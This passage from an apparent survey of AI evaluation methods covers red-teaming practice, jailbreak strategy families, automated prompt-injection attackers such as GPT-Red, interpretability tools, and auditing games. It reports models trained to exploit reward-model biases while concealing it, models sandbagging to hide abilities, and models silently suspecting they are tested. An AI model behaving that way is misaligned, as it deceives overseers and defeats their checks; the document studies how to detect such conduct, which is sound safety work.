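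The researchers built AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer return to an earlier point in a run, edit a message and let the agents continue. They gave it to 14 people, who diagnosed two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages and then tried to steer the agents to the right answer. The participants most often made an instruction more detailed, simplified a task or changed the agents' plan. All of these edits can work without the developer knowing why the model went wrong, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right.

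Participants also had trouble telling whether an edit had made any difference, which is a problem whenever an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose the refund agent drops the euro rows in one run out of five. A developer goes back to a point before step 4, adds an instruction about currencies and gets the right total. The agent would have got it right 80% of the time without the instruction, so one success is weak evidence that the edit helped. It would take 14 correct runs in a row to bring the chance of an unchanged agent doing the same below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%).

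### Finding errors in an AI-written paper

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, studied researchers who had an AI assistant to help question the record. The team started with a paper that an AI system had written about its own work on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or logs, leaving out any that seemed too obvious or nearly impossible to find. Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper.

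The researchers randomly assigned four participants to work with only the paper and the code, and barred them from using AI tools. The other four also had the full record of the research and an audit agent, an AI system that could search the record and answer questions about it.

| Average per person | Paper and code only | With the record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
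| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The four people without the audit agent reported 21 problems, only one of which matched an inserted error. In the other group, 14 of 33 reported problems matched. Some of the unmatched reports may still have been correct, because an AI-written paper can contain errors that nobody inserted.

The difference is large even for such a small study, but the group with the audit agent also had records that the other group never saw, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI. A separate test without human reviewers suggests that the records matter a great deal. Queen and colleagues corrupted 25 of 50 claims from a research report and gave all 50 to an AI auditor. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of corrupted claims it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct. The auditor scored 0.97 out of 1 with the research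 record and 0.27 with the report alone.

People still had to judge what the audit agent told them. It reported a numerical error to one participant, who pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the original claim. The agent then acknowledged confusing two quantities and withdrew the objection. A less confident reviewer might have passed on the mistaken objection.

Even with this help, participants found only about a tenth of the inserted errors in an hour. Those errors were also the kind an audit agent is well suited to finding, because each one contradicted something in the code or the record. The error in the refund total is similar. The final message gives a figure for all refunds, but the query behind it covered only those in dollars, so a reviewer who asked an audit agent which refunds the total included would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

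## How do human red-teamers probe AI systems?

An audit agent can help a reviewer check a total that the refund agent has already reported. Red-teamers have to cause the failure first, and they often decide for themselves what counts as one. Studies of their work deal mainly with language models rather than agents. They also focus more on jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules, than on accidental mistakes like the missing euros.

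### How practitioners describe the work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked language models into abnormal output. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked each of them to suggest others. The group included research scientists, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also invited participants to attack a model on screen, since people often can't fully describe a skill they use by intuition.

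The study used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages and sorted the labels into categories. There was no agreed name for the activity. Six people called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, and others spoke of alchemy or spellcasting.

Inie and colleagues define red-teaming by five traits. Red-teamers look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand and build on each other's discoveries. They also have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, meaning they mix things together without knowing what will work. Some of these traits partly reflect who took part. The researchers were interested in manual work and recruited people who shared their results openly, so they were unlikely to find that red-teamers mostly automate their attacks or keep them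 secret.

The interviews yielded 12 strategies in five families:

| Family | What the red-teamer does | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of a request, such as its style or encoding | 3 |
| Rhetoric | Tries to persuade the model as one might persuade a person | 2 |
| Possible worlds | Describes a setting where different rules apply | 2 |
| Fictionalizing | Borrows a familiar genre, story or role | 3 |
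| Stratagems | Exploits how models work, for instance by asking again in the hope of a different answer | 2 |

The researchers counted 35 specific techniques within these strategies. They call their findings a snapshot, and many of the techniques no longer worked on popular models by publication, though strategies tend to last longer. The list includes techniques people tried but doesn't give their success rates.

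### How close is this to exploratory testing?

Red-teamers work in the same loop as exploratory testers. This loop fits what Inie and colleagues call "reflection-in-action", Donald Schön's term for exploring, trying a move and testing a hypothesis at the same time. Most participants in their study spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack.

They also had trouble keeping records, as did the students who found that a log interrupted their testing. Most had no orderly system for their prompts and results, though many thought they should have one. One participant worked from a grid, with 10 or 20 lines of attack on one side and characteristics such as age and gender on the other. The grid shows which combinations nobody has tried, which is hard to reconstruct from memory.

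Red-teamers can often recognise success more easily than ordinary testers can, because someone trying to get a forbidden answer can usually see whether they have it. Some participants wrote the model's hidden instructions themselves so that they would know if it revealed something it was supposed to keep secret. Success is harder to recognise when a red-teamer is looking for errors such as wrong refund totals.

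One interviewee couldn't recall their team ever failing to make a model misbehave. If skilled red-teamers nearly always succeed, a developer learns little about how safe a model is from a single success. The developer also needs to know how often the attack works, how much effort it takes and how much harm could follow.

### From a jailbreak to a flaw

The second generative red-teaming challenge at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, called for this kind of evidence. Participants tested a version of OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to find flaws that its model card did not mention. A model card is a document that describes a model's strengths and limitations. According to OLMo's card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups.

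One bad answer can't disprove a model card's claim that the model refuses 95% of toxic questions. Suppose a tester asks 20 such questions and the model answers two. It refused only 90% of them, but a model with a true refusal rate of 95% would answer two or more out of 20 about 26% of the time. If it answers 20 out of 200, the claim is much harder to defend, because a 95% model would answer that many or more less than 1% of the time. The tester must also choose the questions fairly. A model can refuse 95% of toxic questions on average and still answer most of the ones a red-teamer picks because they work.

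An analyst at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described winning the prize for the best single submission. The analyst began with a jailbreak, which earned a small bounty. On the second day, the organisers added a harder tier that required hundreds of samples. After talking to an organiser, the analyst realised the target should be the model card, and looked for uses that its warnings did not cover.

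The card did not cover legal advice. The analyst first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misreadings of the law. This worked, but the analyst had to read every reply closely. The analyst then asked about laws that did not exist. Any summary of these laws had to be invented, so the replies were easy to judge. Eight of these prompts worked reliably, and the judges asked for 20. After the analyst supplied 12 more, the organisers added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice.

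The analyst attributes the win to knowing how easily language models make things up and having a sense of which fabrications could hurt someone. These correspond to the system knowledge and domain knowledge that exploratory testers use. Because this is a winner's own account, we can't tell from it how many others used the same approach and found nothing.

The trick with the non-existent laws would also work well on agents. A tester could ask the refund agent to total the refunds for a year when the shop had not yet opened, so any figure above zero would be wrong. This would catch invented figures, but not totals that are too low.

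### What organisations let red-teamers find

Red-teamers inside companies have less freedom to follow a lead. *Organization Matters* describes a typical workflow, pieced together from its interviews in China. A team guesses what the risks are, designs tests, runs them and proposes fixes. The testing often starts late. Eleven interviewees said it began once the software was built, and four said it began just before release. By then, a serious finding could require an expensive redesign.

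On the fifth day of testing, one interviewee's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another team found a way into the system behind a weather app and could interrupt its sensors. The defenders could not fix the problem, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. In a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team.

Some organisations aimed only to satisfy regulators. One interviewee received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. The list works like a software specification, and a tester who checks only against it can miss harmful responses that contain none of the listed terms.

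Red-teamers who worked closely with developers could also become less inventive. One said that knowing how a model was trained led testers to look for bugs where the developers had already prepared defences. In the field study of exploratory testers, by contrast, knowledge of the system helped people recognise more failures than any other kind of knowledge. The same knowledge may help testers recognise failures while narrowing what they choose to test. A team could therefore have outsiders propose tests and insiders help interpret the results.

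Few interviewees used research on real users to decide which harms to look for. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and some described psychological strain from the material they had to view. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, especially outside China. But a red team that reports few flaws may have been stopped early or told to look only for banned words.

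### How much do the instructions matter?

Even without pressure from managers, the wording of a task can steer a red-teamer towards some flaws and away from others. In their review of 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways in which instructions vary:

- **The request:** how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm.
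- **The people and the target:** what expertise participants need, what system they attack and through what kind of access, what role they play and what incentives they have.
- **The rules:** what is allowed, how someone judges the results, what form reports must take, how much time or computing is available, and whether everyone works at the same time.

Instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words, and time limits range from 30 minutes to two weeks.

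The researchers then tested a few of these differences in a simulation:

1. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises for human red-teamers, run by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.
2. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 variants.
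3. The same model followed each variant to write 100 attacks, which an automatic method then refined.
4. They ran every attack against five target models, for a total of 22,500.
5. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

After they removed faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
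| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four properties were statistically significant. How success varied with detail depended on the type of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell steadily as instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it dropped from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%, which explains the recovery in the overall figures. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones were more successful after the researchers adjusted for the other differences.

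The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical difference between harms multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplied them by 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, the first would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%. Neither change is large, and all the factors together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in results.

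The findings on detail are the firmest, because the researchers deliberately varied how detailed the instructions were. Whether instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts they came from, so something else about those texts could explain the difference. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a more capable model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target.

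No person carried out any of these attacks, so the effect on human red-teamers is an inference. Instructions quite likely influence people too, since psychologists have long found that how a problem is presented affects how people respond. The direction of each effect is much less certain. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions may make attacks less successful by triggering safety refusals. A person reading the same definition might instead understand the task better, or might stop looking for harms it leaves out.

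A higher success rate also doesn't mean that red-teamers found more flaws, because a hundred successful attacks can all exploit the same weakness. Organisers therefore shouldn't choose instructions on success rate alone. If a team asks red-teamers only to make the refund agent leak customer data, they could succeed every time without anyone checking the agent's totals.

### What people and automated attackers find

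Automated attackers now do very well when given a clear target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. To compare the model with people, the researchers took scenarios from a 2025 competition, removed each human-written attack, and had the model write a new one in the same place. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the human average with a single attempt and did better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red beat both by a wide margin.

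This comparison measures how well an attacker exploits a scenario that already exists. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. They also had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it lowered a price and cancelled another customer's order. People had chosen those goals and given GPT-Red a simulation to practise on.

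An earlier study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a hacking-challenge platform run by the company Dreadnode. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6%. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who used automation.

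The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose whether to automate, and those who could write the code may have been more skilled to begin with. The classification also partly depended on effort. In the first round of labelling, Mulla and colleagues counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who tried three prompts and gave up would count as a manual failure. Users who combined both approaches solved 63.1%, less than the 76.9% for pure automation, but they may have automated only after getting stuck on a hard challenge.

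*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against comparing averages in this way. Open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human success rate. An automated attacker may also make thousands of attempts in the time a person makes a few, so success per attempt is a poor measure of either.

Automated attackers are weaker on unfamiliar goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on others. Its successful attacks were also slightly less varied on average than those of the untrained model. OpenAI's team also saw attacks become less varied when it trained an attacker against a single defender, and reduced this effect by using many defenders. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking how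 varied attacks are as well as how often they succeed.

None of these comparisons measures how many different flaws people and machines each find in the same amount of time. The evidence supports using automation to search a known scenario thoroughly. The evidence for relying on people to think of the scenario is weaker, because so far their advantage at this is mostly expected rather than demonstrated. For the refund agent, an automated tester could try every quarter and mix of currencies, but someone would first have to realise that currencies were worth testing and supply the correct totals.

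### Letting people steer an automated attacker

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two. Their system rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of a persona, a short description of an imagined person. In a test without human participants, they compared it with RainbowPlus, an automated method that varies the type of risk and style of attack. Averaged over six target models, RainbowPlus succeeded 15.3% of the time. Adding automatically generated personas of expert red-teamers raised this to 22.3% and made the prompts slightly more varied. Personas of everyday users produced the most varied prompts but succeeded only 16.0% of the time.

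The researchers then gave 11 industry practitioners an interface where they could write their own personas. Each participant spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes using lists of risks and attack styles, and 30 minutes using the persona tool. All but one wrote a persona based on themselves. People writing in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content, while writing as a fictional character gave them some distance from it.

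Participants who edited the AI's prompts more often had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is a better use of time than writing more personas. But each edit is also another chance to succeed, and writing personas leaves less time for editing. With 11 participants, both correlations are also very uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94.

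Several participants didn't follow the AI's suggestions closely but valued them as starting points for their own thinking, especially when they were stuck repeating the same idea. One saw a suggestion about a persona's technical skill and came up with a different approach based on professional urgency. Using suggestions this way could help counter testers' preference for familiar tests. The study can't show that it helped them find more flaws, though, because everyone used the three methods in the same order and had already practised by the time they reached the persona tool. One participant noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, which is a reason not to substitute personas for members of that group.

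### Does red-teaming have agreed aims?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six well-known exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, how to do it or what to report. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two of the exercises involved six or seven months of work before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led a company to withhold its model.

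The review argues that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. It doesn't dismiss the practice, and in all six cases red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The researchers propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what would count as success, who is on the team and who is responsible for fixing what the team finds.

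The DEF CON challenge answered several of these questions. It had a fixed model, a written standard to test against, judges who asked for statistical evidence, and a model card that the organisers could correct. Even so, its prizewinner described AI red-teaming as very ad hoc. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues reported that the field still lacked consensus on scope and criteria and concentrated too much on individual models. They proposed examining the whole system at every stage from the first idea to retirement. For an agent, that would include its tools, its data and the people who act on its answers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise found no standard way to measure success, and argued that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

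Reporting was still uneven in 2026. In the review of 228 exercises and methods, some teams published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend that teams unable to publish their instructions at least describe them using the thirteen dimensions. A reader could then tell whether "no wrong totals found" means that testers tried many currencies or that nobody asked them to check the totals.

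## Do interpretability tools help people find hidden flaws?

Red-teamers can count how often the refund agent drops the euro rows, but they can't learn why from the count. Interpretability researchers have traced real flaws using tools for looking inside a model. In controlled tests, however, these tools have often helped investigators little, and asking the model a wider range of questions has usually worked better.

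### What the tools show

A language model turns each word fragment it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates a new list at each layer. These numbers carry information about the text and about what the model is likely to write next, but nobody can read them directly.

| Tool | What the investigator gets | Possible use on the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of the patterns, or features, active at some point in the text, each with a short label | See whether a feature for exchange rates is active when the agent writes its filter |
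| Probe | A score for one property, such as deception | Check the agent's justification for signs of dishonesty |
| Attribution method | A score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output | Find out whether the currency column influenced the filter |
| Natural language autoencoder or activation oracle | A description in ordinary words, written by another language model | Read what the model represented just before the filter |
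| Intervention | The output after the investigator changes some activations | Weaken the exchange-rate feature and see whether the filter disappears |

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features from data, typically between 16,384 and 262,144 of them according to *DECODE* (2026). A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at texts that activate it. A probe detects a single property that the researcher chooses in advance. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher supplies examples with and without the property, and training finds weights that separate them. Researchers can therefore use a probe to check for a flaw they already suspect, but a sparse autoencoder is better suited to a more open search.

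Natural language autoencoders are a newer tool made of two models trained together (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must contain information about the original activation.

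### From a suspicion to a test

Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Nobody had planted this flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how they investigated it:

1. They read the autoencoder's descriptions for a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.
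2. The prompt mentioned vodka, which could have triggered the switch. They changed the word to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.
3. They looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it.
4. They searched the training data and found faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

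The researchers got the lead from the tool, then confirmed it with independent evidence. Anyone with access to the training data can see the mismatched examples without relying on the autoencoder's descriptions.

### How well do people read the output?

Early studies of people using interpretability tools involved much simpler models. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each also had one of two tools that chart how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction. The researchers had planted defects in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

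Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump in predicted income at age 38. One decided that it made sense, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart was accurate, because the model did treat 38-year-olds differently. The mistake was to take this as a fact about incomes instead of a sign of a problem with the data. The data had four such defects, and participants raised doubts in 11 of 44 cases, even though the researchers counted any hint of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

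Training may change how people use these charts more than how well they read them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 experts and 11 novices use one of the same tools. The experts formed hypotheses about the data first and consulted the charts selectively, while the novices let the charts guide them. The novices answered 81% of the questions about the model correctly and the experts 74%, but with so few people, this gap could easily be due to chance. All the participants were 30 or younger, so even the experts were early in their careers.

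Finding a flaw that nobody has thought of is harder. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with image models trained to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a tag in the corner of a picture. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. Some participants saw explanations from one of three kinds of tool, and others saw only the model's predictions. Half the groups were also warned about possible irrelevant cues. None of the tools helped people detect the problem without the warning, and only one helped those who were warned, provided the cue was visible. That tool measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, so it can't reveal a cue the user hasn't considered.

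*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compared two kinds of interpretability tools on a benchmark of 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make an image model give a wrong answer. Attribution tools can highlight a trigger only in an image that already contains it. Feature synthesis tools generate images that strongly activate the model, so they can reveal a trigger the investigator has never seen. The seven existing synthesis tools did better than the 16 attribution tools, but still had much room for improvement.

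### Teams searching for a planted flaw

Researchers have since used language models in auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In an influential 2025 game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented research about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing.

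*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game and that inspecting active features led teams to the objective.

People can't replay an auditing game because they already know the answer, so researchers have had AI agents play it instead. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to success.

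Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented research. The successful autoencoder may have worked largely as a complicated way to search that research. When they tried a sparse autoencoder trained only on general text, its features revealed individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but didn't help agents discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in its reward model. A natural language autoencoder did help agents discover this, even when they had no access to the training data.

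Agents that could search only the first stage of training data did better at finding the flaw than those that could search all of it. The agents seemed to assume that the flaw came from the later stages, so those with access to that data spent most of their time searching it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models, which the earlier game lacked, so a team could lose by accusing one. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks. The other three didn't, but the red team could give them odd habits to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the ones that sandbagged.

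| Phase | Time | Main methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, varying prompts, probes | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 more person-hours | Additional training of the models | 2 of 5 |

A team that accused every model without examining any of them would also have scored two out of five. In the first phase, the blue team accused all three innocent models and missed one sandbagger, which the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. Probes for deception gave that sandbagger high scores on many tasks, but the blue team wasn't sure what the probes were detecting and didn't rely on them.

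The investigators had reason to doubt the probes, which also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, habits that the red team had planted to mislead the investigators. They did no better when they judged behaviour without probes. One innocent model was a copy of a weaker model that they already knew to be harmless, with added layers that did nothing. They expected it to be more capable than the original and became suspicious when it wasn't.

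Additional training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct example of a task, the sandbagging models performed that task to their full ability. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a developer could use it more reliably to remove sandbagging than to prove that a model was doing it. The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such teams succeed.

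### Does a tool's own score predict its value?

*AuditBench*, a larger test with AI investigators, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

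| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated red-teaming conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a wide range of automatically generated opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a wide range of automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

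The two most successful additions here use a second language model to produce varied inputs, and neither uses the internals of the model being examined. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate. On models with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. Results also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigating agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16.

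Sheshadri and colleagues call the broader problem the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can reveal relevant evidence without helping the investigator. In one case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code. They were like the programmers who clicked on the faulty line without recognising it. Other tools misled agents. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time following up. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer current, might avoid some of these mistakes.

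Natural language autoencoders have a similar gap between their training score and their usefulness. Their developers measure how well the second model rebuilds activations:

score = 1 − (error using the description) / (error using the average activation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the description removes 70% of the error, but a flaw could lie in the remaining 30%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the score doesn't measure whether a reader can tell a true account of the model's processing from a false one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that performance on every auditing task they tried improved early in training, but could get worse on some tasks as training continued.

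Benchmark results also depend on how researchers planted the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in these models, but only 16% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers blended the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how real flaws arise, the average was 11%.

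Among the 163 models with planted biases in *How to train your model organism* (2026), those that mentioned their bias most often were also the easiest to catch through conversation (a correlation of 0.79). A flaw that the model never mentions, and that training has spread through its computations, is harder to find than most flaws in the benchmarks, so success on planted flaws probably overstates how well the same tools would find natural ones.

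### How a false explanation can look right

An investigator who does find something still has to decide whether to believe it. Kaur and colleagues showed how easily a wrong explanation can pass. They surveyed 197 data scientists about the same census model:

1. They calculated how much each input contributed to the model's predictions.
2. For 97 participants, they rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important, and vice versa.
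3. They showed the other 100 participants the correct charts.
4. They asked everyone how reasonable the explanations and the model seemed, and whether the model was ready for use.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations. People with the altered charts had less confidence in the model, but considered it about as ready for use as the other group did. One of them said it made "actual sense" that college education, full-time work and marriage pointed to a high income. Participants had little besides common sense to check the charts against, and people can think of a reason for almost any ranking of education, work and marriage.

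Labels for features can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is weakly active when the refund agent writes its filter. The 20 texts that activate it most strongly are all about foreign currency, so the researcher labels it "foreign currency". But the feature is also weakly active in 980 other texts, most of which mention prices in dollars. The label describes only the top 2% of the texts and may have nothing to do with the refund run. A colleague might also look at the same 20 texts and choose "international banking" instead. *DECODE* reports that different automatic labelling methods often give contradictory explanations of the same feature, that measures of the explanations' quality can also disagree, and that there is no correct label to check them against.

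A good result can also mislead researchers if they don't know what result the method would give on meaningless input. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) tested a method that infers which properties of words a model has learned. The method still scored highly when given random and corrupted features, so a high score was not evidence that it worked.

Readers can't rely on how helpful an explanation feels. In the user study for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people rated explanations most helpful when a model had written them independently of the original reasoning. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers.

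### Testing an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the activations it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The autoencoder's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

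This is good evidence that the planned rhyme influenced the output, but the change worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd verses. The result also doesn't confirm the rest of the description, and these descriptions often contain invented details. The false confessions in *AuditBench* show that an intervention can also create behaviour that wasn't there before.

A second safeguard is to run the tool where it should find nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how often Claude suspects it is being tested without saying so. Their method flagged 4% of conversations in records of real coding work, so they treated that as roughly the background rate. But the result can depend on the comparison set. In the sandbagging game, one innocent model looked deceptive when compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger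 and more varied set.

Researchers can also check an explanation by testing its predictions. Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, but more realistic questions should make it less suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote more realistic versions of the prompts for 11 tests, and their measure of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The measure is still only useful for comparisons. On one test, it detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 word fragments from each long response.

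*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used predictions to test interpretability tools on flaws that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that the inputs 10 and 2 would give numbers from 2 to 9, but the code gives 2 to 11. If the names "max" and "min" had misled the model, renaming them should prevent the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in one of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

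The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether each change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

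The agents could only read activations, so the result isn't evidence against interventions. A human expert might also have learned more from the same output. But someone with access to the model can often make the change instead of predicting its effect. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete automated investigation at one or two dollars.

A developer could add an exchange rate to the refund agent's database and change nothing else. If the agent left out the euros because it had no rate, it should now include them. If it still omits them as often over many runs, the missing rate was not the cause. This experiment requires no interpretability tool, although finding a feature for exchange rates might have given the developer the idea.

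## How much do the flaws found depend on the tester?

Two people who test the refund agent separately will probably find different flaws. One might report the missing euros, while the other reports that the agent counts cancelled refunds. Usability researchers have measured this difference, called the evaluator effect, since the 1990s. In their studies, evaluators look for features of a product that confuse or obstruct its users, often by watching recordings of people trying to use it.

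### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is any-two agreement. For each pair of testers, researchers divide the number of flaws that both found by the number that at least one of them found. They then average the results over all pairs.

Suppose tester A finds flaws 1, 2, 3 and 4, tester B finds 3, 4 and 5, and tester C finds 1 and 6.

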